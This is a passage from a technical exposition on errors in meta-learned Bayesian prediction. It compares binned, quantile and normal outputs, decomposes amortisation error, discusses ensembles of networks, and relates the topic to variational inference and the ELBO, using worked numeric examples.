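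The prediction for the next insect is then practically normal, with mean 14.2 cm and standard deviation 2.31 cm. For other sets of three lengths the cut can fall closer to the centre, for instance if all three insects are tiny. Even then the form error of a normal output stays below 0.001 nats, because the variation between individuals smooths out the edge. The prior clearly affects the shape of the prediction only before the first measurement, when the exact prediction is a lopsided curve and the best normal output has a form error of 0.27 nats.

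An awkward prior therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large form error. As measurements accumulate, the posterior narrows and the exact prediction approaches the distribution of individuals within the task, so the form error eventually depends on the shape of that distribution rather than on the prior. The error disappears if individual lengths are normally distributed, as in the examples with the exponential prior and the unknown variance, but it remains for the species with two sexes, whose lengths are not normally distributed.

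### What the theorems about bins guarantee

Bins can reproduce peaks, gaps and skewed shapes that a single normal cannot. Müller and colleagues prove an approximation theorem for them. Take any distribution p with a finite density that is positive everywhere and continuous almost everywhere. For every ε > 0, there is a set of bins and a Riemann distribution q on a bounded range with

KL(q || p) ≤ ε

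The proof builds q by giving each bin the highest density that p reaches there and rescaling the bars so that their total area is one. The bound depends on the probability that p places inside the range, and it approaches zero as the range widens and the bins become finer. The theorem does not specify how many bins are needed to make the bound small.

The theorem bounds the reverse divergence, KL(q || p), but the training loss contains the forward one, KL(p || q). The difference matters because p has positive density outside the range of the bins, where q has none. An outcome there makes the log loss infinite, so the forward divergence is infinite for every bounded set of bins. The half-normal tails solve this problem if the exact prediction has a finite variance, but the theorem covers only the version without them.

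Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give a result that is closer to what happens in training. They fix a range from a to b and train only on outcomes inside it. The best possible output then gives each bin the exact probability of that bin, divided by the total probability inside the range. The remaining error obeys

TV(p, q) ≤ L w (b − a) / 2 + ε

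TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. L is the steepest slope of the exact density, w is the width of the widest bin, and ε is the probability outside the range. The first term shrinks in proportion to the bin width, while the second doesn't depend on the bins.

For the insects, a range from −1.1 to 21.1 cm covers 99.8% of lengths under the original normal prior. With bins of 1 cm and the exact forecast after lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm, the bound is 0.52, but the actual distance is about 0.04. The bound is loose because it assumes the steepest slope over the whole range, so it is more useful for estimating how fast the error shrinks as the bins narrow than for estimating the size of the error.

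Measured by KL divergence, the form error shrinks even faster as bins get narrower. For a normal prediction with variance v and narrow bins of equal width w, it is about w²/(24v). For the insect forecast, that is 0.008 nats with 1 cm bins and 0.002 nats with 0.5 cm bins. The approximation fails when the prediction is much narrower than a bin. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.05 cm that falls inside one 1 cm bin has a form error of about 1.6 nats, because the output must spread its probability over the entire bin.

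### Measurements of bins, quantiles and normal outputs

Müller and colleagues compared a binned output with a normal output, using a Gaussian process as the prior over functions. Under this prior, the values at any set of points are jointly normal. For each version, they tried the same four learning rates and evaluated the best one on a fresh sample. The bins did much better. But the exact prediction under this prior is normal, so only the bins had form error. Their advantage must therefore come from easier training, and the experiment does not show whether a flexible shape helps.

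A plausible mechanism is that the derivative of the normal log loss with respect to the mean, (m − x)/s², becomes very large when the forecast is narrow. The noise in this experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and for a forecast that narrow, a typical error of one standard deviation produces a derivative of 100. With bins, the derivative of the log loss with respect to a bin's score is the forecast probability of that bin, minus one if the outcome fell there, so it always lies between −1 and 1. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) cites research by Imani and White that is consistent with this mechanism, in which binned losses smooth the loss surface and reduce the variance of the gradients. Later analysis by Imani and others attributed the gains to better internal representations rather than to the form of the loss alone.

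Kang and colleagues measured how the number of bins affects the error. They trained transformers with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 bins on Bayesian linear regression with five input variables and on a Gaussian process with two. They could compute the exact prediction in both cases. As the number of bins grew, the total variation distance from the exact prediction fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law would. They cut off the exact prediction at the same range as the network's, so the results include the error from the bins but not from the missing tails. The exact predictions were all normal distributions, and sharper or more irregular shapes might need more bins.

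There is less evidence on quantiles. In preliminary experiments, Qu and colleagues found that quantiles gave a lower root-mean-square error than either bins or training on squared error, but this measures only the accuracy of a single best guess. To check the whole predictive distribution, they ran the network on four artificial problems where the true distribution was known, including one in which a tenth of the outcomes had four times the usual noise. The predicted densities followed the true ones closely in their plots, but they did not report a divergence between the two. Prior Labs compute quantiles from the bins of TabPFN-3 and report that it ranked first on pinball loss in their internal benchmarks, so a model trained on bins can apparently still give good quantiles.

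Outside meta-learning, *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compared twelve models for forecasting financial returns, which have heavy tails. The models combined different architectures with three kinds of output: a single value, a normal distribution and a mixture of normals. At the 5% quantile, both kinds of distribution had a lower pinball loss than the single value, and architecture changed the loss by no more than about 5% among models with the same kind of output. The distributions' advantage was smaller at the 95% quantile. Predicting a distribution instead of a single value seems to have mattered more here than the choice between a normal and a mixture, but the loss at these two quantiles depends very little on how well a model fits the far tails, where a normal fits returns worst.

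The benefit of a flexible shape is clearer when predictions have two peaks. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, Park, Park and Chang (2026) used held-out data to adjust the prediction regions of TabPFN and TabICL so that they contain the outcome with a chosen probability. These regions can consist of separate intervals. On problems with two peaks, they were shorter on average than those of two methods that return a single interval, and all three methods came close to the target probability. A normal output could not produce separate intervals in this way, because its region of highest density is always a single interval.

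### The limits of finer bins

Finer bins do not help with outcomes beyond the last edge. The probability outside the range may be small on average but large for a particular context. The range that covers 99.8% of insect lengths ends at 21.1 cm. For a species whose exact forecast is centred on 20 cm, about 31% of the probability lies above that limit. Only about one species in 5,000 has a forecast centred that high, so the error barely affects the average loss.

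Bin edges that follow the prior have a similar weakness. With 100 equally probable bins for the insects, the bins near 10 cm are 0.09 cm wide, the last ordinary bin on the right is about 1 cm wide, and the half-normal tail covers everything above 18.4 cm. For the species centred on 20 cm, this tail has to represent three quarters of the forecast, but its density is highest at 18.4 cm and falls from there. Quantile outputs handle such cases better because their edges move with the forecast.

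The tail also has to fall slowly enough. Under a half-normal tail, the log loss grows with the square of the distance from the edge, so its average is infinite if the exact prediction is a Student t with one or two degrees of freedom, however many bins there are. Under an exponential tail, the loss grows only in proportion to the distance, so its average is finite whenever the exact prediction has a finite mean.

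Users can add further form error after training. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) converts the bins of TabPFN-2.5 into a smooth density by interpolating between bin centres on a grid of 200 points, which extends 5% beyond the range of the training data on each side. The interpolation removes the steps between bins, but the grid discards any probability the network placed outside it.

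A larger number of bins also means more outputs to learn. A normal output links all values of x through two numbers, whereas the softmax has a separate score for each bin. Its formula does not treat neighbouring bins as similar, so the network has to learn this from examples. Müller and colleagues observed that it does, and that its predictions are smooth. With 5,000 bins, the number Prior Labs use in TabPFN-3, a simulated outcome falls into a given bin on average only once in 5,000 draws if the bins are equally probable. Simulated data are easy to produce, so the drawback is mainly the extra computation.

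Park and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the coverage of their regions at one input can differ from the average coverage. The bound depends on the largest probability in any single bin, which finer bins can reduce, and on the total error in the bin probabilities, which may grow when there are more to estimate. They prove the bound but do not measure which number of bins is best.

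An experiment in another field did find that binned outputs had a disadvantage, which grew with the number of bins. *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (2026) trained a model to point at places in an image, either by producing coordinates digit by digit or through a new output layer with one value per grid cell along each axis. The new layer was less accurate than the digits by 0.8 percentage points with 10 cells per axis, 1.4 with 100, and 2.2 with 1,000. Part of the gap may come from what the model had already learned about numbers, which helped only the digits. In the prediction problems of Kang and colleagues, by contrast, the error was still falling at 256 bins, the largest number they tried.

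## Errors from the network and its training

Binz and colleagues call meta-learned inference approximate because of its functional form, but they also name two other conditions for a close match with Bayes' rule. The network must be able to compute the exact prediction for every context, and training must find weights that do so. They see little problem with expressiveness, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But that result guarantees only that some width is enough, so a given network may still be too narrow. They are more cautious about training, and cite work by Wang and others (2021) in which meta-learning failed to find the Bayes-optimal solution.

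Classification isolates these two causes because its form error is zero. Hülskamp and colleagues still found a small error when they compared classifiers with a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run. Any part of that error not due to inaccuracies in the run must come from the network and its training.

In regression, the form of the output can magnify a network's mistakes. TabICLv2 predicts 999 quantiles, and the density between two neighbouring quantiles is 0.001 divided by the distance between them. For the insect forecast, neighbouring quantiles near the centre are about 0.006 cm apart. If every second quantile were wrong by half the distance to its neighbour, which is only 0.003 cm near the centre, the log loss would rise by 0.13 nats, but the continuous ranked probability score would change by only about a millionth of a centimetre. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute most of the log-loss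 gap in their regression test to this effect, since the network nearly matched the reference on the ranked score. The form error itself is small for the insect forecast, because 999 exact quantiles would describe it very well.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Hülskamp and colleagues split the amortisation error of a trained network into three parts. As before, R is the average log loss over the prior and M is the number of simulated data sets:

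- approximation error = R(best possible weights) − R(exact prediction)
- estimation error = R(weights that best fit the M data sets) − R(best possible weights)
- optimisation error = R(weights that training produced) − R(weights that best fit the M data sets)

The approximation error includes the form error, but it can be positive even when the form error is zero. Suppose an insect network outputs a normal distribution but can only centre it on the sample mean. After three lengths, a normal distribution could match the exact forecast, but no setting of the network's weights produces it. The approximation error is then 0.016 nats, and only a more capable network reduces it. Nagler expects longer contexts to require more capacity, because the exact prediction is close to the prior average after one observation and becomes a more complex function as data accumulate.

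More simulated data reduce the estimation error. A network with three weights (a slope, an intercept and a standard deviation) can express the exact insect forecast after three lengths. If we fit these weights to M simulated species, standard theory gives an average estimation error of about 3/(2M) nats for large M, or 0.0015 nats with 1,000 species.

No comparable rule exists for the optimisation error. The loss of a large network has many low regions, and neither longer training nor a larger network guarantees that gradient descent ends in the best one. Nagler adds that large networks usually train on their simulated data only once and never reach the best fit. The optimisation error can be negative, because stopping short of the best fit to a small training set may improve predictions on new tasks.

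### How the estimation error shrinks

Hülskamp and colleagues measured the estimation error on small versions of TabICLv2 and on nanoTabPFN, a compact reimplementation of TabPFN. For each of several values of M, they trained four networks with different starting weights and different simulated data. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so at small M the networks trained on the same data sets many times. They then subtracted the loss of a reference network, trained on at least a million data sets, from the average test loss.

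The estimate fell in proportion to M^(−α), with α between 0.86 and 1.14 depending on the architecture and size, which agrees with the expected rate of 1/M. Over the whole range, it fell 30- to 50-fold. The reference network is also imperfect, so the method cannot give the exact size of the estimation error, but the rate of decline supports the view that simulated data can make this error negligible.

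The approximation and optimisation errors are harder to separate because nobody can compute the best possible weights or, for priors like these, the exact prediction. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore looked at how much separately trained networks differ.

### Shared and removable error

Let q₁ to q_K be the forecasts of K networks and q̄ their average. For any target p,

average of KL(p || q_k) = KL(p || q̄) + E_p[log q̄(x) − average of log q_k(x)]

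The last term is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If p is the exact prediction and we average over the prior, the left side is the average amortisation error of the K networks. On the right, KL(p || q̄) becomes the *shared error*, which remains after we average the networks' forecasts, and the last term becomes the *removable error*, which that averaging eliminates.

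For the coin that landed heads in three of four tosses, the exact probability of heads is 2/3. If one network forecasts 0.60 and another 0.75, their errors are 0.009 and 0.017 nats, or 0.013 on average. The average of the two forecasts, 0.675, has an error of only 0.0002 nats, so averaging removes nearly all of the error. If both networks forecast 0.75, averaging does not reduce the error at all.

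The removable error equals the reduction in log loss from averaging the networks' predictions, so researchers can estimate it on simulated data without knowing the exact prediction. It gives a lower bound on the networks' average amortisation error, but agreement between networks doesn't show that they are right.

Disagreement between networks fell much less than the estimation error. Hülskamp and colleagues counted how often two networks chose different classes on real data sets. This rate dropped quickly up to about 10,000 training data sets and then flattened. Beyond that point, it fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for the TabICLv2 networks. The flattening is less convincing for the nanoTabPFN networks, whose rate still nearly halved, from 6.7% to 3.7%. Simulated test data showed the same pattern.

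Larger networks also helped only moderately. Increasing the TabICLv2 networks from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced the rate on simulated data from 9.4% to 8.2%. Since the estimation error had almost vanished, Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to optimisation error, possibly combined with approximation error. They interpret this as separate training runs reaching different solutions, which still differ when given more data.

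These measurements allow a rough comparison with the form error. On simulated data, the average divergence of each network's forecast from the group's average forecast was 0.016 nats for the smallest of the four sizes of TabICLv2 network and 0.014 for the largest. This approximates the removable error if the average forecast is close to the exact one. In the example with an unknown variance, a normal output had a form error of 0.195 nats before any measurement. The priors differ and the shared error is unknown, but a badly chosen form can evidently cause a much larger error than the disagreement between networks. With a flexible form or a finite number of classes, the network and its training matter more.

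### Why some errors persist

The benefit of averaging came mostly from a small fraction of test points, and hardly at all from points that the networks predicted with confidence. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the points with the largest benefit are "plausibly" rare under the prior, so they contribute little to the training loss. For example, a kind of context that occurs once in 100,000 tasks appears about 15 times in a training run of 1.5 million data sets, and each time it shares a weight update with 63 other data sets. Two networks can therefore make different predictions for such contexts and still have almost the same average loss.

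The comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo supports this explanation only in part. The error was greatest at large context sizes that appeared rarely in training, and it grew when the researchers stretched the inputs beyond their usual range. But it was also concentrated near the boundary between classes, where inputs need not be rare. Predictions there may be harder to learn because a small shift in the boundary changes the probabilities considerably.

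### Averaging several networks

Hülskamp and colleagues tested how much averaging helps. They trained eight TabICLv2 networks at each of three sizes and four at the largest size, each on its own simulated data, and applied them to 30 real classification data sets. With contexts of 1,000 rows, within the training range, averaging improved the log predictive density (the log loss with its sign reversed) by 1.7 to 3.1% over the average single network. The largest networks gained least. At 10,000 rows, far beyond the training range, the gain was 1.8 to 2.8%. At 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size performed about as well as a single network of the next size up.

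Varying the weights around one trained solution helped less. Sampling weights near those of each ensemble member improved the ensemble by at most 0.42%. Fitting a normal distribution over one network's weights and averaging over its samples improved results by 0.2 to 2.5% within the training range and did not improve them beyond it. Most of the attainable benefit therefore came from separate training runs.

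To test whether the gain came from small networks and short training, the researchers trained eight networks of TabICLv2's full size, 27.5 million parameters, in three stages. On 170 real data sets, the ensemble's advantage over the single networks was 0.8% after every stage. On contexts of more than 10,240 rows, the single networks improved by 6.0% from the first stage to the last, but the ensemble's advantage stayed between 0.7 and 0.9%. The networks were trained for only 27.5% of the official number of steps, so longer training might still narrow the gap. The gain on real data is also not a pure measure of removable amortisation error, since networks can disagree because a task differs from those in training.

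An ensemble of eight networks needs eight times the computation for each forecast, so it loses some of the speed that makes amortised inference attractive. Four networks achieve about 85% of the gain from eight.

### The amortisation gap is a different quantity

The *amortisation gap* is a concept from variational inference. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) studies models that generate data x, such as images, from hidden variables z. An encoder network takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior q over z, usually a normal distribution that treats the hidden variables as independent. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals log p(x) minus the reverse divergence KL(q || p), where p is the exact posterior over z.

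Let q* be the member of the chosen family that is closest to the posterior for one particular image. Then

KL(q || p) = KL(q* || p) + [KL(q || p) − KL(q* || p)]

The first term on the right is the *approximation gap*, which comes from the choice of family. The bracketed term is the *amortisation gap*, the loss from using one encoder for all images instead of searching for the best q for each.

| Term | Distributions compared | KL divergence | Error from the chosen family |
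|---|---|---|---|
| Amortisation error | exact prediction and network output | forward | included |
| Approximation error | exact prediction and output with the best possible weights | forward | included |
| Approximation gap | exact posterior and best member of the family | reverse | the whole gap |
| Amortisation gap | encoder output and best member, each against the exact posterior | reverse | excluded |

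The insect example shows how much these measures of error can differ. Suppose an encoder ignores the prior and, after lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm, outputs a normal posterior for the species mean with centre 14.33 cm and variance 1.33. The exact posterior is also normal, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortisation gap is 0.14 nats. The resulting prediction for the next insect has a forward divergence of only 0.03 nats from the exact prediction, because variation between individuals hides part of the error about the species mean.

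To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues optimised q separately for each of 1,000 images, or 100 in the most difficult data set. On handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortisation gap was 1.34. On images of clothing, they were 3.06 and 4.22 nats, and on simplified colour photographs, 14.75 and 37.47 nats. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 nats for digits and 3.09 for clothing. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another way to reduce the amortisation gap, which is to refine the encoder's output for each data point. This takes extra computation.

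A richer family can also reduce the amortisation gap. Cremer and colleagues kept a trained decoder, the network that turns z into an image, and fitted new encoders without hidden layers. Replacing the independent normal distribution with a more flexible one lowered the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortisation gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats, because the extra parameters made the encoder more capable. An improvement after a change of functional form is therefore weak evidence that the old form was the problem. The same caution applies to the advantage of bins over a normal output in the experiment by Müller and colleagues.

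The relative sizes of these gaps do not carry over directly to prior-data fitted networks. In a variational autoencoder, the decoder trains together with the encoder and can learn a model whose posteriors suit the chosen approximating family. The approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.63 nats when the decoder grew from zero to four hidden layers. A simulator with a fixed prior cannot adapt like this. Encoders also train on a finite set of images and can overfit, so *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting their capacity, though too little capacity widens the amortisation gap. Prior-data fitted networks train on fresh simulated data, which largely removes this reason for keeping a network small.

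### Three costs of imitating a Gaussian process

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) gives a more detailed account of where a network loses accuracy. Each task is a function drawn from a Gaussian process, and its context is n locations x with noisy function values y, called labels. A latent neural process encodes each pair (x, y), averages the encodings, and turns the average into a normal distribution over hidden variables z. A decoder then produces the forecast. In the theoretical analysis, both the exact forecast and the network's forecast are normal, so there is again no form error.

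The variance of the exact forecast at a new location x* is

k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

where k is the kernel, the function that gives the prior covariance between two locations. K contains the covariances among the context locations, k* those between the context and x*, and σ² is the noise variance. The labels do not appear. The insects are a simple case of this, since the posterior variance after three measurements is 1.16 whatever the lengths are.

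The network, however, calculates its variance from an average that mixes locations and labels, so the labels affect the variance, which Young calls label contamination. To measure it, Young trained a network on functions with a prior variance of 1, then held the context locations fixed and repeatedly drew new functions and noise. The network's predicted variance should not have changed between draws, but it varied with a variance of 0.30 with 5 context points and 0.21 (a standard deviation of about 0.46) with 1,000. When Young kept the function fixed and redrew only the noise, this variance fell from 0.015 to 0.0008 as the context grew. More context therefore averages out the noise but not the influence of the function.

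Young recommends predicting the variance from the locations alone. This is right for a single known Gaussian process, but Young warns that it may hurt when tasks vary more widely. For example, if a biologist does not know how much individuals vary within a species, the spread of the measured lengths should affect the width of the forecast.

Another error arises because the average has a fixed number of dimensions, d, and cannot preserve every detail of the context locations. A kernel can be written as a sum of patterns of decreasing importance, and a d-dimensional summary can keep at most the d leading ones. For smooth functions of one variable, Young's bound on the resulting error falls like e^(−cd²) for some constant c > 0. For the rougher functions of a Matérn-3/2 kernel, it falls like 1/d³, so doubling d divides the bound by eight. Both bounds assume that the encoder learns the leading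 patterns. In networks trained on three smooth kernels, the encodings captured at least 98% of each of the four leading patterns.

The remaining error is an amortisation gap, which arises because one encoder must handle all contexts. Suppose the encoder describes each location between 0 and 1 by the single feature √2 cos(πx). The features of locations 0.10 and 0.90 average to zero, as do those of 0.45 and 0.55. The exact posterior variance of z is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, whose features are both near zero and carry little information. An encoder that receives only the average must produce the same output for both pairs. If it uses a compromise variance, its average divergence from the two posteriors is 0.10 nats.

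The remedy is *second-order pooling*, which averages products of features instead of the features themselves. With one feature, this means averaging its square, which gives 1.81 for the locations 0.10 and 0.90 and 0.05 for 0.45 and 0.55. With d features, it produces d(d + 1)/2 numbers, exactly as many as the posterior covariance matrix contains. The theoretical gap then falls like 1/n² instead of 1/n. With three features, Young's simulations gave the following gaps:

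| Context points | Averaged features (nats) | Second-order pooling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 |

Fitted curves fell as n^(−0.81) for averaged features and n^(−1.75) for second-order pooling. These figures come from the best linear estimate of the posterior covariance given each summary, not from trained networks. The advantage of second-order pooling disappeared with eight features and 50 context points. The paired-locations example also suggests that the error comes less from sharing an encoder than from the information lost in averaging, since a shared encoder with a sufficient summary could give the right answer for both pairs.

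Prior-data fitted networks use attention, which weights context points by relevance instead of averaging them equally. Young leaves open whether attention can recover the second-order information, so the measured rates may not apply to these networks.

### Small networks as models of human error

Engineers try to reduce approximation error, but cognitive scientists sometimes introduce it on purpose to model the systematic ways people deviate from Bayes' rule. *Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to the prior, and *conservatism* means giving too little weight to new evidence. Suppose 90% of the insects in a field belong to species A and the rest to species B, and that 20% of A and 80% of B have a red mark. The probability that a marked insect belongs to A is 69%. Someone who ignores the base rates would answer 20%. Someone who gives the evidence half its proper weight in log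 odds would answer 82%.

In a study reviewed by Binz and colleagues, Dasgupta and others (2020) trained networks on many probability problems and varied the number of hidden units, the intermediate values that a network computes. With a single hidden unit, the network reproduced several human biases, including base-rate neglect and conservatism. This is plausibly because one unit can form only one weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot adjust the balance between prior and evidence to each problem.

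Cognitive scientists see such errors as a possible consequence of limited resources. Exact inference is too demanding for most problems, so many researchers conjecture that people approximate it. An approximation can go wrong in many ways, so researchers must make this conjecture more precise before they can test it. They can do so by training a small network. Training minimises the network's average loss over the training tasks, so if it succeeds, the remaining errors are those of the best strategy available to a network of that size. Researchers call a strategy *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited resources.

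Binz and colleagues distinguish limiting a network's hidden units, which reduces the memory needed to run the learned algorithm, from limiting the information stored in its weights, which shortens the algorithm's description. In a 2022 study by Binz and others, networks with a limited description length learned to choose between two options using simple rules. They used only the most important feature when it was known which one that was, and weighted all features equally when it was known only whether each feature counted for or against an option. People used the same rules under the same conditions. Approximations based on sampling or variational inference usually limit only the effort of running an algorithm, and Binz and colleagues regard the ability to limit both this effort and the description length as unique to meta-learning.

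Even if a network with limited capacity shows the same bias as people, limited capacity may not be the cause of the human bias. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, describe the reason for base-rate neglect as unclear. The modeller chooses the network's size and training tasks, and either choice can change which biases appear. If training stops at poor weights (optimisation error), the network's mistakes are not those of the best strategy for its size, and the resource-rational explanation no longer applies. Repeating the training from different starting weights would partly check for this.

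## Variational inference and the evidence lower bound

The amortisation gap compares a shared encoder with a separate search for the best approximation to each data set's posterior. That search is standard variational inference. The statistician picks a family of distributions over the unknown quantities θ, and an optimiser searches for the member q that minimises the reverse KL divergence to the posterior, KL(q || p(θ | D)). *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes the method as usually faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo but less well understood.

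### Deriving the bound

The posterior contains the evidence p(D), which is usually out of reach, so the divergence looks impossible to compute. But the logarithm of the posterior is log p(D, θ) − log p(D), where p(D, θ) = p(θ) p(D | θ) is the joint density, the prior times the likelihood. Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(q || p(θ | D)) = E_q[log q(θ)] − E_q[log p(D, θ)] + log p(D)

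The evidence doesn't depend on θ, so it stands outside the average. Rearranging gives

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q || p(θ | D)), with ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D, θ) − log q(θ)]

The left side is the same for every q, so changing q to raise the ELBO by 0.1 nats lowers the divergence by 0.1 nats. An optimiser can therefore minimise the divergence by maximising the ELBO, without computing the divergence itself. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

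Maximising the ELBO requires only the joint density, which takes far less computation than the evidence. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each of n observations belongs to one of K clusters with unknown means. The evidence is a sum over all Kⁿ ways of assigning observations to clusters. With five clusters and 100 observations, the sum has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ terms. The joint density for one set of means and assignments is a product of only 205 factors, one for each mean and two for each observation.

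The ELBO can also be written as

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q || p(θ))

The first term favours values of θ that explain the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

A single ELBO value does not show how good the approximation is, because the log evidence is unknown. The training loss of a meta-learned network has the same limitation. Some statisticians still choose between models by comparing their ELBOs. Blei and colleagues say this sometimes works but has no theoretical justification, since a model can have a lower ELBO merely because its posterior is harder to approximate.

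### One run on one data set

For the insects with lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm, let q be a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Apart from a constant, the ELBO is

−[(16 − m)² + (12 − m)² + (15 − m)² + 3s²] / 8 − KL(N(m, s²) || N(10, 9))

Suppose the search starts at the prior, with m = 10 and s² = 9. The ELBO is then −16.34 nats. The log evidence is −7.85 nats, so the divergence from the posterior is 8.48 nats. The derivative with respect to m is 3.25, so a gradient step of size 0.5 moves m to 11.63. The next step takes it to 12.55, and after ten steps it is within 0.02 cm of 13.77. The derivative with respect to s² is 1/(2s²) − 3/8 − 1/18, which is zero at s² = 1.16. The family contains the exact posterior, so the search ends there, and the ELBO equals the log evidence at that point.

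In most models the average over q has no formula, so the program estimates it. It draws standard normal noise ε, sets θ = m + sε, and evaluates log p(D, θ) − log q(θ) at each θ. Because θ is an explicit function of m and s, the program can differentiate the estimate with respect to both. To forecast the next insect, it averages p(x | θ) over q.

A fourth measurement changes the ELBO, so the optimiser has to run again. Binz and colleagues describe this as starting from scratch, although in practice the optimiser can start from the previous answer.

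With several unknowns, the usual choice is a *mean-field* family, which treats them as independent. Suppose the posterior of two unknowns is jointly normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field normal under the reverse divergence gives each a variance of only 0.19. A forecast that depends on their sum would then use 0.38 as the variance of the sum, when the true value is 3.8. The forward divergence would keep both variances at 1 and give the sum a variance of 2. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally underestimates the posterior variance, which they attribute to its objective. They also cite several studies in which its predictions did not suffer, so the effect on a forecast depends on which combinations of unknowns the forecast uses.

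### How the objectives differ

Binz and colleagues say that variational inference and meta-learning differ in their loss function and in when the optimisation happens. The table adds three more differences.

| | Standard variational inference | Meta-learned prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution approximated | posterior over θ | posterior predictive distribution of x |
| Divergence minimised | reverse | forward |
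| Data in the objective | one data set | all contexts, weighted by the prior |
| Optimisation | for each new data set | in the outer loop only |
| Required from the model | values of the joint density | samples |

The forward divergence from the posterior, KL(p(θ | D) || q), is an average under the posterior. Estimating it for one data set would require posterior samples, but obtaining such samples is the original problem. Expectation propagation, which uses the forward divergence on single data sets, works around this by approximating one factor of the posterior at a time.

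Averaging over simulated data sets removes the obstacle, as Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, explain. Drawing a data set from the evidence and then θ from its posterior produces the same pairs as drawing θ from the prior and then a data set from θ. Hence

E_D E_{θ|D}[−log q(θ | D)] = E_θ E_{D|θ}[−log q(θ | D)]

and the right side needs only a simulator. The exchange is valid only if the data sets come from the assumed model. The reverse divergence is an average under q, which is always easy to sample. It therefore works for a single data set or for any collection of data sets, including real ones, but the program must be able to evaluate the joint density at each sample.

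Standard variational inference runs a full optimisation for the user's data set alone, however unusual that data set is under the prior, whereas a meta-learned network can perform poorly on rare contexts.

### A posterior with two peaks

Let the posterior over a single unknown θ be an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −4 and 4, each with variance 1. We want to approximate it with one normal distribution.

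The reverse divergence is smallest when q matches one of the two peaks, for instance with mean 4 and variance 1. The posterior density is half that of q almost everywhere this q puts probability, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A normal wide enough to cover both peaks would put much of its probability in the gap between them, where the posterior density is tiny. The search's starting point determines which peak it finds.

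The forward divergence is large when q gives low density to values that are likely under the posterior, so the best q has to cover both peaks. As with the best normal output for a prediction, it has the exact mean and variance of its target, here 0 and 17. The forward divergence at this optimum is 0.72 nats.

If the next observation is θ plus normal noise with variance 1, the exact forecast again has two peaks, each with variance 2. The normal on one peak gives a forecast with mean 4 and variance 2, and the wide normal gives a forecast with mean 0 and variance 18.

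| Approximation to the posterior | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Extra log loss of the forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 4, variance 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 | 7.3 |
| mean 0, variance 17 | 2.10 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

The forecast from one peak is slightly better than the exact one when the outcome comes from that peak, and far worse when it comes from the other, with an average log loss of 17.8 nats instead of 2.5. The wide forecast avoids such large losses but assigns 36% probability to outcomes between −2 and 2, which occur about 8% of the time.

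The ranking can reverse if both peaks imply the same prediction. For example, if the next observation is the absolute value of θ plus noise, the normal on one peak gives almost the exact forecast. The wide normal assigns a probability of 37% to absolute values below 2, when the correct figure is 2%. Such equivalent peaks are common. Swapping the labels of two clusters in a cluster model, or two hidden units in a neural network, changes the parameters but not the predictions.

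A meta-learned network with a binned output avoids both errors because it never represents θ. In the first case, it can reproduce the forecast's two peaks, and bins of width 1 add only about 0.02 nats of form error. In the second, it needs only one peak. The binned output is essential here because a network with a normal output, trained on the same log loss, would produce the wide forecast and lose 0.41 nats.

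A variational family can be flexible too, for example if q is a mixture of two normals. That family contains the exact posterior, but the optimization may not find it. If both components start near the same peak, almost no samples from q fall near the other peak, so the estimated gradient contains no information about it.

### Amortisation with either objective

The contrast in timing applies only to standard variational inference. Binz and colleagues concede in a footnote that it does not hold for amortised methods such as variational autoencoders, which maximise the ELBO during training but need only one encoder pass for each new image. The choice to amortise inference is therefore separate from the choice of objective.

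Mittal and colleagues compared the objectives on otherwise similar networks. Each network read a whole data set and output an approximate posterior over the parameters of a known model. One version minimised the forward divergence on simulated pairs of parameters and data. The other minimised the reverse divergence, which is the same as maximising the average ELBO. The parameters included the mean of a normal distribution, the means of a mixture of normals, and the weights of linear and nonlinear regression and classification models. The nonlinear models were small neural networks. The approximate posterior was either a normal distribution with independent components or a normalising flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a more complex one through a series of invertible functions. Of the three architectures they tried, the transformer generally did best.

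The table gives some of the transformer's results on new simulated data sets. The mixture had two clusters in five dimensions, and the regression and classification models were nonlinear. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, ran separately on each data set.

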